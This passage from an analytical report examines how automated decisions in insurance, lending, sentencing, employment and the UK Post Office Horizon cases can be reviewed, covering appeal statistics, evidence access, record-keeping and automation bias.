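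The contractor naviHealth handles requests for several insurers and belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth processed half of all requests for nursing facilities and refused 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

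That figure barely sets naviHealth apart. It handled half of the requests and refused a larger share of them than other reviewers did, so it must have issued about 58% of the refusals. If patients appealed its refusals as often as everyone else's, an overall reversal rate of 95% means that insurers also reversed about 92% of the other appealed refusals. The practice of refusing nursing care and then approving it for nearly everyone who appealed was common across these insurers, whoever did the first review.

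The inspector general's summaries of the two reports do not mention an algorithm, so the 97% is not a measured error rate for any software. In the summaries, the inspector general asks whether insurers train and oversee their contractors appropriately. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* raises the same concern about the other two kinds of facility.

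The concern about software comes instead from an inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which used insurers' internal documents. Two of the subcommittee's members recalled the inquiry in a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare (Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent bought naviHealth, and refusals of care after a hospital stay rose while insurers were investing in predictive technology. The insurers insisted that human reviewers made every final refusal, but the subcommittee documented ways employees may have been pressured to follow the software's recommendations.

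This evidence gives good reason to suspect automation bias, but a decision to spend less on nursing care could also explain both the rising refusals and the rising investment. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare to name the predictive technologies it uses and explain how it uses them. Settling the question would require comparing the software's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and any appeal result in the same files. HHS OIG wants Medicare's administrators to collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. Those two items would identify naviHealth's cases but not what its software had recommended.

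High reversal rates still justify examining the case files. Becker's reports that UnitedHealthcare reversed its decision in 99.7% of nursing-facility appeals. An insurer that reverses nearly every refusal that is appealed needs to explain why it issued them. The refusals could result from missing documents, or from a habit of refusing first because few patients object. Either way, the 82% of refused patients who did not appeal did not get this second review.

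### Why New York and California differ

Overturn rates from independent doctors may be a better guide to error because insurers aren't judging their own decisions, but the available figures from New York and California don't show what part software played in the refusals. Rahim and colleagues (2026), in a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, analysed 51,394 health insurance appeals that New York's outside reviewers closed between May 2019 and December 2025. The reviewers fully or partly overturned 46.7% of the refusals, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. In California, doctors who review refused treatment for injured workers overturned 10.2% of refusals in 2025, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026). Only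 a physician may refuse or reduce a treatment in California.

Part of the gap comes from how the two states count. New York's rate is the share of cases in which the patient won at least in part. California's 10.2% is the share of individual treatments, and one case may involve several. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *2025 Independent Medical Review (IMR) Report* (2025) also gives results by case for the last three months of 2024. Reviewers overturned the whole decision in 7.6% of those cases and part of it in another 6.5%, so California's rate by New York's method was about 14%.

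The way cases reach outside review probably explains much of what remains. A New Yorker must first lose an internal appeal to the insurer, and patients, doctors and other carers often write several letters in the process. Most people give up or never start. The campaign group People's Action (2025) puts denials in the state at more than 59 million a year, and MHANYS's *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* gives 9,805 outside appeals for 2025. That is about one appeal for every 6,000 denials, although many of those denials may concern billing questions that no doctor could settle. People who persist this far are likely to have strong cases, or at least doctors who believe they do.

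An injured worker in California can request independent medical review of a refusal by signing a pre-filled form and sending it with the decision letter within 30 days. The employer's side pays for the review. Young and Bullis (2026) explain in *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes* that this is the only way to challenge a refusal issued on time, so in the early years some lawyers submitted virtually every one. In 2025, treatment requests from 81 doctors accounted for 42% of the disputes. Reviewers issued 152,351 decision letters that year, about fifteen times the number of outside appeals in New York, although California's scheme covers only injuries at work. By Shavell's reasoning, appealing takes the worker so little effort and expense that the decision to appeal indicates hardly anything about whether the refusal was wrong.

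California also turns away many of the cases in which a new document would change the result. A refusal doesn't qualify for review if the insurer's side made it because it never received a test result or examination it had asked for. This rule excluded 8,396 applications in 2024. Joseph Dov Bruch, who co-wrote the study, acknowledged that reviewers in New York may receive more information than the insurer had. Some of New York's reversals may therefore be due to the added information rather than a bad decision by the insurer.

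The two states' reviewers also see different treatments. New York's reviewers overturned 78.4% of 6,469 refusals of home healthcare. In California, nearly a third of disputes concern drugs. Insurers have good reason to limit muscle relaxants, and reviewers upheld more than 97% of refusals to cover them in 2024. In about one dispute in eight, the insurer's doctor had accepted that the treatment was necessary and only cut the quantity or changed the purchase terms.

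But the mix of treatments cannot explain the whole gap. New York's overturn rates ranged from 30% to 78%. The highest rate among California's main categories in 2024 was 23.1%, for consultations and similar services. However those categories are weighted, California's average would still be below New York's lowest rate. For surgery, New York's reviewers overturned more than half of refusals, while California's overturned 15.8%. The patients within each category may differ between the states, however, and operations on workers' backs are not typical of surgery in general.

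The standard of review may affect overturn rates as much as intake does. In California, the treating doctor, the insurer's doctor and the independent reviewer must all follow the same state treatment guidelines. The reviewer is in effect checking whether another doctor applied those guidelines correctly, so the two should usually agree. In New York, the refusals come from many insurers, and Healthcare Dive lists outdated clinical criteria, human error and inappropriate conduct by insurers among the possible causes of reversals there. If an insurer's criteria are out of date, an outside specialist can find a refusal wrong even though the insurer followed them exactly.

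Young and Bullis, who work for a research institute of the workers' compensation industry, conclude that California's reviews confirm the accuracy of refusals in nearly 90% of cases. The reviews do show that a second doctor usually agrees with the refusal. How many refusals were wrong depends on s and f in the formula above, which nobody has measured. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong refusals and mistakenly reverse 10% of correct ones, a 10.2% overturn rate means only 0.3% of refusals were wrong. If they never reverse a correct refusal but miss half of the wrong ones, 20% were wrong. And if a guideline is mistaken, both doctors can follow it correctly, and their agreement will still count as evidence of accuracy.

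New York's overturn rate also rose, from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025. If more patients had begun to appeal with weaker cases, the rate should have fallen, so the rise may mean that insurers' refusals have become less sound. It could also mean that patients sent better evidence or that reviewers became more willing to disagree with insurers. The study did not examine causes. Recorded appeals more than doubled, from 4,128 to 9,805, but the data begin on 31 May 2019, so the 2019 count seems to cover only seven months and the true growth is probably much smaller.

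Health insurance figures from four states support the idea that overturn rates depend heavily on the type of case. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* describes a study of 51,236 cases from New York, California, Washington and Oregon. Reviewers overturned 46% of decisions overall, but the rate varied widely between states. New York supplied about two-thirds of the cases, so its results largely determine the overall rate. The California cases came from health plans, not from the scheme for injured workers. UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* reports that reviewers in the same four states overturned nearly a third of 941 refusals involving genetic tests for cancer.

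### Better ways to measure error

The most direct remedy is to have a competent person check a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody challenged. The inspector general did this with Medicare Advantage refusals for the 2022 report. Its reviewers found that 18% of the refused payment requests met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurers' own billing rules. According to HHS OIG, most of these wrong refusals happened because someone had overlooked something, such as a document, or had not programmed or updated the insurer's system correctly. Appeal statistics would not have shown that software was part of the problem.

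The 18% covers all refusals in the sample, whether or not anyone had appealed, so it can be used to estimate the missing quantity in the table above. Suppose that 18% of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024 were wrong, including all of the 9.3% that insurers reversed. The remaining 8.7% must then be among the refusals that nobody appealed, which gives those an error rate of about 10%. On that basis, appeals caught about half of the errors. The estimate is weak because payment requests, which providers submit after treatment, differ from requests for permission beforehand, and because the sample predates 2024. But unlike the other rows in the table, it is based on someone having read the files.

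A sample drawn to measure errors need not be large. If reviewers read 400 randomly chosen refusals that nobody had appealed and found 80 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 20%, plus or minus about four percentage points. In the Medicare calculation, this would narrow the estimated share of errors caught to between 30% and 40%. A similar sample of approvals would measure the errors that patients never report. An agency can also recheck a whole class of past decisions, as Michigan did with its automated findings of unemployment fraud, but the harm may have occurred years earlier.

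Sampling solves the problem of who appeals, but it doesn't correct for a reviewer who leans towards or against the first decision. In a blind second review, the reviewer decides the case from the original file without seeing the first result. The inspector general's exercise was not blind, because its reviewers knew they were examining refusals. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals drew cases at random for a second check, but the checker saw the decision. California's reviewers receive the insurer's determination along with the medical records. A blind version for Medicare would mix refusals with approvals, remove the outcome and any software recommendation from each file, and keep later documents separate. The reviewer would decide once on the original file and again with the new documents. Comparing the two decisions would show how many reversals were due to better evidence.

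Blind review also makes it possible to measure how far reviewers agree, by giving the same file to two of them. California's uphold rate of about 90% is a real measure of agreement between two doctors, but an inflated one if the second tends to defer to the first. Even without deference, raw agreement flatters reviewers who nearly always give the same answer. Suppose that two doctors each refuse 90% of requests, picking them at random. They will both refuse 81% of the time and both approve 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of files without reading any of them. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the reviewers actually achieve:

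kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two doctors agreed on 90% of files, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. At that level, a patient's result would depend a good deal on which doctor opened the file, and some reversals would only replace one doctor's opinion with another's. A high kappa would remove that worry, but it would not reveal a systematic error in guidelines that both doctors had to follow. Finding such an error requires testing the guidelines themselves, for instance by checking what happened to the patients whose treatment both doctors would have refused.

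## What information does a reviewer need?

To do more than repeat the first decision, a reviewer needs information that could contradict it. For example, if a patient's file contains a false entry, two doctors who read it can reach the same wrong answer. How much information the reviewer needs depends on what went wrong.

### A reason, a record and a test

Suppose Ruth Keane applies for a loan. The lender's software estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves anyone who scores at least 80%. Ruth scores 77%, so the software refuses her, and the lender writes that her debts are too high for her income. She could object to that reason if it were unlawful or plainly absurd, but she can't tell which debts the lender counted.

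Next, the lender shows her the evidence behind the decision: the data it held on her, her score and the pass mark. The data include a debt of 600 to the benefit agency, the same debt that the tribunal cancelled. With a copy of the tribunal's decision, Ruth can prove that the lender relied on a false entry. But the lender may answer that it would have refused her anyway.

To settle that, someone has to run the software again without the debt. If the score rises to 82%, Ruth has proved that the false entry is why she was refused the loan. Tests can also expose faults unrelated to her records. If changing only her postcode raises the score by ten points, the lender has to explain why her postcode is relevant to repaying a loan.

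Evidence access is the ability to obtain the inputs, outputs and logic needed to test a decision, which goes beyond hearing the reason for it. Where software applies a fixed rule, a reviewer can often do the test by hand, as the tribunal did with Ruth's debt. Nobody can work out a statistical model's score that way, so the reviewer has to rerun the model or trust someone who can. (Whether the model works well across thousands of applicants is a question for auditors, who need deeper access.)

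### Why an explanation can miss the error

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have led to a different result. Ruth's lender might write that it would have approved her loan if her income had been 50 a month higher. Organisations can produce these explanations cheaply and without revealing how the model works, and anyone can understand them.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two things people might want from an explanation. The income figure is useful to someone who accepts the refusal and wants to know how to get a loan next time. It doesn't help someone who thinks the refusal was wrong and needs evidence of an error, because it has no bearing on the false debt.

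They also prove a more general limit. Let x be Ruth's data and x′ the same data with an income 50 higher, and assume that two such similar applicants ought to get the same answer. Then:

correct answer for x = correct answer for x′

software's answer for x ≠ software's answer for x′

At least one of the software's two answers must be wrong, but the error could be its approval of the imaginary applicant with the higher income, and Ruth's refusal could still be right. The assumption can also fail, because a lender may have good legal reasons to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and any pass mark separates some people who are almost identical. Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar results for two other common methods, one that estimates whether each item of data raised or lowered the score and one that looks for a few facts that are enough to determine the result.

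They then ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a refusal by its own standards. One kind is proof that the data were wrong, together with a rerun on the correct data that changes the decision. A lender that trusts its model should accept the new result, and can reject it only by doubting the model.

A reviewer may also need relevant facts that the model didn't use, such as a loan applicant's signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence doesn't make decisions wrong more often on average, provided that the predictions are the best possible both with and without the extra evidence. But a lender rarely has a model that includes the extra fact, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

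They also count disagreement between equally good models. When engineers train a model, they make some arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the process. Imagine that the lender had trained 100 models in this way, all equally accurate overall, and that 60 of them refuse Ruth while 40 approve her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 40 of the models get her case wrong. So if the lender picked its model at random:

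chance of a wrong answer for Ruth ≥ the smaller of the two shares = 40%

This is a good reason for somebody to look at Ruth's application again. It seems a weaker reason to approve the loan, because we can't tell from the calculation which group of models is right. If the true data justify a refusal, the 60 models that refused her were correct.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to replace the decision. The false debt on Ruth's file meets the triggering standard, and the rerun at 82% meets the overturn standard. Disagreement between models meets the triggering standard at most. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that justifies reversal. Huang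 and Grote ask only for enough to trigger a review, so they can be more generous to counterfactual explanations.

Counterfactual explanations can be most useful for detecting discrimination. If a model would have approved an applicant had she been white, with everything else unchanged, its dependence on race is itself wrong, whatever the correct score was. But many counterfactual explanations are true of the same refusal, and the lender chooses which one to send, so it could hide the role of race by citing income instead. Testing every combination of suspect characteristics is also impractical, because three characteristics give 7 combinations and ten give 1,023.

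Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to look for. They would limit the number of questions, since unlimited access might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. For simple data errors, they recommend the much easier step of showing people their records and asking whether the information is correct. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for the applicant. Showing her the record would reveal the mistake directly, whereas a counterfactual explanation would reveal it only by luck.

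### Do people with evidence win?

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025, about four-fifths of them American. In each case, an algorithm had played a material part in a decision against someone, though people were often involved too. Stewart counted a case as won if it ended in a judgment or court order for the challenger, a regulator's finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

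He coded access as full if the challengers obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. Access was partial if they had the outputs or could infer a pattern from overall figures. It was absent if the system stayed opaque throughout.

| Evidence access | Won | Lost | Still running | Share of resolved cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
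| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with some access to evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without it won 1 of 11. The one win without evidence came from California, where the state had locked large numbers of people out of unemployment benefits and reversed course after a public outcry. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among challengers with evidence, those who had received a detailed explanation won about as often as those who had received none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

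These figures can't show that access causes success. In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, 50 strong ones will win and 50 weak ones will lose, with or without access. If judges order disclosure in 45 of the strong claims and 5 of the weak ones, challengers with access will win 90% of the time and those without it 10%. These rates are much like the real figures, even though access changed none of the outcomes.

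Stewart acknowledges this problem and lists ways it could arise. Lawyers turn down clients whose case they can't prove, claimants who gain access and find nothing may give up before a ruling, and defendants may settle when the documents look bad. His measure of access also partly measures the strength of the case. In borderline cases he coded access as partial if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as absent if they made only general claims. People with strong cases are more likely to make specific claims.

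Stewart did all the coding himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he gave 47 of them the same access rating, so he was consistent, but another person might have rated the cases differently. He also gives the number of resolved cases lost without access as 10 in one table and 12 in another. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still running, so the 9% could change a good deal.

The six losses coded as having full access were all cases against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He concludes that a challenger must first obtain evidence and then find a law that recognises the claim. The idea is sound, but these cases support it only weakly. Courts dismissed all six before the claimants could demand internal documents, so the claimants had made allegations about the algorithms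 without examining them. In one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court relied on the law about aiding terrorism rather than on Section 230. Recoding the six as cases without access would give 101 wins out of 103 with access and 1 out of 17 without.

Stewart proposes a right to test the system before any lawsuit, with up to 50 queries per person. If lawmakers adopted it, people with weaker cases would also get evidence, so the success rate would probably fall, as it does under automatic referral. But some of them would learn early that the decision was right, and others would find an error they could not have proved before.

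### Two secret scores

Two American courts considered secret scores within a year of each other and reached different results. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated its teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated from their pupils' test results. People decided whom to dismiss, but the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective, and it defined ineffectiveness by the score.

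SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher could get but still failed to reproduce the scores. Even if someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because that meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score.

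In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. He relied on an earlier case in which the government had fired two air traffic controllers over a drug test after the laboratory destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. The judge reasoned that teachers likewise had to be able to check their scores. He did not order SAS, the company whose software produced the scores, to reveal its code. He said that if a public body can't give people a fair hearing without exposing a company's secrets, it should drop the policy rather than disclose them.

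The teachers won this point without proving that any score was wrong, but they lost on whether the scores measured good teaching. The judge held that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", as long as the method has some rational link to its purpose. With full access, a teacher might have proved that SAS had used the wrong pupils' results, but showing that the method was poor would not have won the case. This case is a better example of Stewart's second gate than the platform cases.

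The two sides settled in October 2017, before a final judgment. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported that the district would stop using the system. The union's account, in American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, describes a narrower promise that the district would not dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers have no independent way to test them.

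Eric Loomis had less success at the Wisconsin Supreme Court in July 2016, in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*. A judge had sentenced him to six years in prison after reading a report from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The manufacturer kept the formula secret. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, Loomis could check his answers to 21 questions about his criminal history, but not how the software turned them into a score, so he had much of the record but no test, as those terms were used for Ruth's loan.

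The court upheld the sentence, mainly because the score had been only one factor and had not determined the result. It required warnings instead of access. According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), any report to a sentencing judge that includes a COMPAS score must list the tool's limitations, including that nobody had tested it on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but still can't tell whether a particular score is too high or too low.

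One member of the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote separately that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Her colleagues had asked both sides how the software worked and received few answers, yet they refused to let the manufacturer submit a brief. (Stewart quotes the phrase "a significant problem" as the court's verdict on the software's secrecy, but it comes from this separate opinion and describes the judges' own ignorance.)

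The courts differed mainly over how much the score had counted. An organisation can describe almost any score as one factor among several when a person signs the decision. Houston made this argument too, but it failed because the teachers could point to the official target and to dismissal letters that cited low scores. A reviewer therefore needs evidence about how people used the software's output as well as about the software itself.

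### What European law lets people see

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitled her to meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. She and the agency disagreed about how much it had to reveal, and a court in Vienna referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

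In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in case C-203/22, that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the agency could then choose which differences to describe. However, the GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of their own data, so a person in Ruth's position could find the false debt that way.

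The court also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is involved. In Houston, the secret stayed hidden and the policy became indefensible, whereas the European ruling lets the authority or court examine the secret on the person's behalf. That helps the person only if the authority or court can understand the information.

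Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to run their own tests and to learn how much equally good models disagree. The Court of Justice didn't order either. The right to an explanation of the logic also covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, although the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

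Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of an AI system the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions that people make with the system's help. Examples include decisions about credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't give them a right to inspect the evidence or run a test.

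Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, under the Act's original timetable. A week earlier, an amending law came into force that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the uses that Article 86 covers, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 itself was not postponed, but it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before then.

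### The Post Office and the burden of proof

In Britain, missing evidence did the most harm in cases involving an accounting system called Horizon. From 1999, the Post Office required subpostmasters, who ran its local branches, to use this software, which Fujitsu supplied. When Horizon recorded more money than a branch actually held, people rather than the software decided what to do. The Post Office treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt, sued some subpostmasters, and prosecuted many others for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence, and the Post Office itself had brought most of those cases.

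These defendants had an independent external review, a trial in court, but the rules of evidence put them at a disadvantage. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement after the Law Commission, its adviser on law reform, criticised it as impractical. From then on, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless the other side produced some evidence that it was not.

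That presumption may be reasonable when both sides can examine the computer. But a subpostmaster could see only the transactions on her own screen, while Fujitsu kept the detailed records and a log of known errors. To obtain those records, she had to give a reason to suspect a fault, and the best evidence of a fault was in the records themselves. In effect, judges required evidence strong enough to overturn Horizon's figures before they would allow the enquiry that could produce it.

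Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, defended himself without a lawyer when the Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 the High Court held that, because he had signed off his accounts, he had to prove they were wrong. He couldn't prove this and lost the case. Before Seema Misra's trial for theft in 2010, her lawyers asked repeatedly for information about Horizon's faults. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

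This changed when 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office together. They could afford experts, and they obtained the error log, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained faults that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew.

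The presumption remained in force after the scandal. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it in criminal cases, but Parliament had not replaced it by the end of that year. A return to the old rule would burden prosecutors, who might have to prove the reliability of every text message and breath test. A narrower reform could require an organisation to disclose error reports, recent changes and audit results before it may rely on the presumption. This would give the defendant some means of finding the fault she is expected to prove.

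### Records that make review possible

Disclosure is useful only if somebody kept the records. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations plan for review from the time they decide to buy or build a system. They took the idea from English administrative law, under which judges mostly ask whether an official followed a proper process. A judge can check whether an official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant without knowing how the official's brain works. Similarly, a reviewer can check which data went into a model, and which of its outputs an official relied on, without understanding all of its mathematics.

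Cobbe and colleagues divide the life of a system into four stages. The last column below applies their scheme to the cases in this section.

| Stage | Records to keep | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose and legal basis; assessments of likely harm; contracts and specifications | Whether the supplier must provide information when someone challenges a decision, as SAS refused to do in Houston |
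| Model building | Where the data came from and how staff prepared them; training and test procedures | Whether anyone tested the model on people like the challenger, which nobody had done for COMPAS in Wisconsin |
| Decision-making | The person's data; the output; what the official saw and did with it; the consequences | Whether a false entry, such as Ruth's cancelled debt, changed the result |
| Investigation | Error reports, audits, corrections and disclosures | Whether the organisation already knew of the fault, as Horizon's error log could reveal |

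Contracts with suppliers are easy to overlook because organisations sign them long before anyone complains. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how software had calculated a rental subsidy and was refused because the system belonged to an outside company. They recommend that buyers make sure they can audit a supplier or compel it to provide information. Some records never exist because the people who design and run a system don't realise that a reviewer might want them.

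Keeping every record also causes problems. A huge archive of personal data is a privacy risk, and an organisation can hide an important document by disclosing it among thousands of others. Cobbe and colleagues suggest choosing records according to who is likely to need them. Ruth needs her own data in plain language, while a court may need the contract and the test results.

To rerun a decision, the organisation also has to keep the version of the software that made it. If Ruth's lender refused her in April and updated its model in June, running her corrected data through the June model would not show what should have happened in April. Stewart would require organisations to test against the original version and keep logs for three years. If the evidence were missing, the organisation would have to justify its decision without it. That would reverse the position of the subpostmasters, who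 suffered when they lacked records that someone else held. But three years may be too short. Some Horizon prosecutions were well over a decade old when the High Court ruled on the software, and under a three-year rule the Post Office could lawfully have destroyed the logs long before then.

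## What expertise and independence does a reviewer need?

Good records don't help much if the reviewer can't recognise the fault in them or has reasons to overlook it. The courts that convicted subpostmasters were independent of the Post Office, but they could not tell whether a shortfall came from a fault in Horizon or from theft.

### Matching knowledge to errors

Suppose software advises an insurer to stop paying for a stroke patient's nursing care after 14 days. A doctor reads the file and sees that the patient still chokes when she swallows. The doctor can say the advice is wrong without knowing how the software arrived at 14 days, just as New York's medical reviewers can overturn a refusal without studying the insurer's software.

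A doctor who reviews a refusal of coverage needs to know the legal standard as well as the medicine. If the policy covers only care that a trained nurse has to give, a doctor who asks what would be best for the patient may overturn a correct refusal. In other cases, the reviewer needs to know only the legal standard. A lawyer could have compared the amended statute with a plain description of what the system did and found the error that cancelled Australian job seekers' payments.

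Finding the cause of a faulty data match may require a technician. Sergio Ramirez could easily show that he was not the man on the government's list, but somebody had to examine the matching rule to discover that TransUnion's software ignored dates of birth and would therefore mislabel thousands of other people. However, a technician can confirm that a program follows its specification without noticing that the specification misstates the law.

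Reviewers of predictive models also need some knowledge of statistics. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. A later tribunal case concerned a request for statistical information from Ofqual. Alshehri (2025), in *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, argues that a tribunal without technical knowledge would struggle to tell whether the size of a statistical effect pointed to bias. Alshehri infers this from the kind of evidence involved and doesn't show that the tribunal misread anything.

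### Why people defer to computers

Even a reviewer with the right knowledge may not use it. Researchers first noticed automation bias in aircraft cockpits, and they distinguish two kinds of mistake it causes. A commission error is following a computer's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an official confirms Ruth Keane's false debt with her payslips on the desk. An omission error is missing a problem because the computer gave no alert, as when an official never considers waiving a debt because the software has no field for hospital stays.

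Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, cite a review of 74 papers that found automation bias in many fields. People are more prone to it when they have several tasks at once or when the computer's answer is hard to verify. A job that demands too little attention can have the same effect.

Expertise in the subject does not stop reviewers from being misled by wrong automated recommendations. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guide *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and were less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation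 with a short, easy-to-follow explanation. An explanation written to help a patient understand a decision could therefore make a reviewer less likely to question it.

The most recent of these experiments, by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's research centre, involved 1,400 professionals and covered recruitment and lending. Some decided without software, while others received recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and that they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. More training in how the software works would not have changed those priorities.

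In three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to act as school board members and decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a written assessment and a number predicting how well the teacher would perform. One group was told that the number came from an algorithm, and the other that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the experiments, and the civil servants in the third experiment followed it less. That experiment took place soon after a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm in childcare benefit cases, which may have made them wary.

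These experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so they don't show that people check a computer's answer properly. A reviewer who defers equally to both will still miss errors. The second experiment also found that participants relied more on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, that is, when the score matched a stereotype. Kazim and Tomlinson add that officials may defer more once they are used to software that is usually right. If so, experiments with unfamiliar tools could understate the problem.

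### Does human oversight work?

Many laws nevertheless rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches share two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't do the checking these policies expect, and the promise of checking makes faulty algorithms look safe to use.

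The second flaw also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility than the officers who trusted it.

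Giving people the power to overrule software can make decisions worse. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. An official then reverses 50 of them at random. On average, this corrects 2.5 errors and creates 47.5 new ones, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 95. Reversals reduce errors only if more than half of them are of wrong decisions. How often people agree with the software doesn't show whether they meet that test. EDPS mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The recommendations they rejected in the other 5% may have been mostly right or mostly wrong.

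Green acknowledges some evidence on the other side. An evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also accepts that better design could help, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer, but he would not rely on it. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm publicly, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they use it.

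EDPS is more hopeful about oversight but sets four conditions for it, taken from Sterz and colleagues (2024). Its guide is mainly about staff who supervise a system while it runs, so the last column below shows how the conditions apply to a tribunal that decides the case afresh.

| Condition | Official who checks the software | Tribunal that decides afresh |
|---|---|---|
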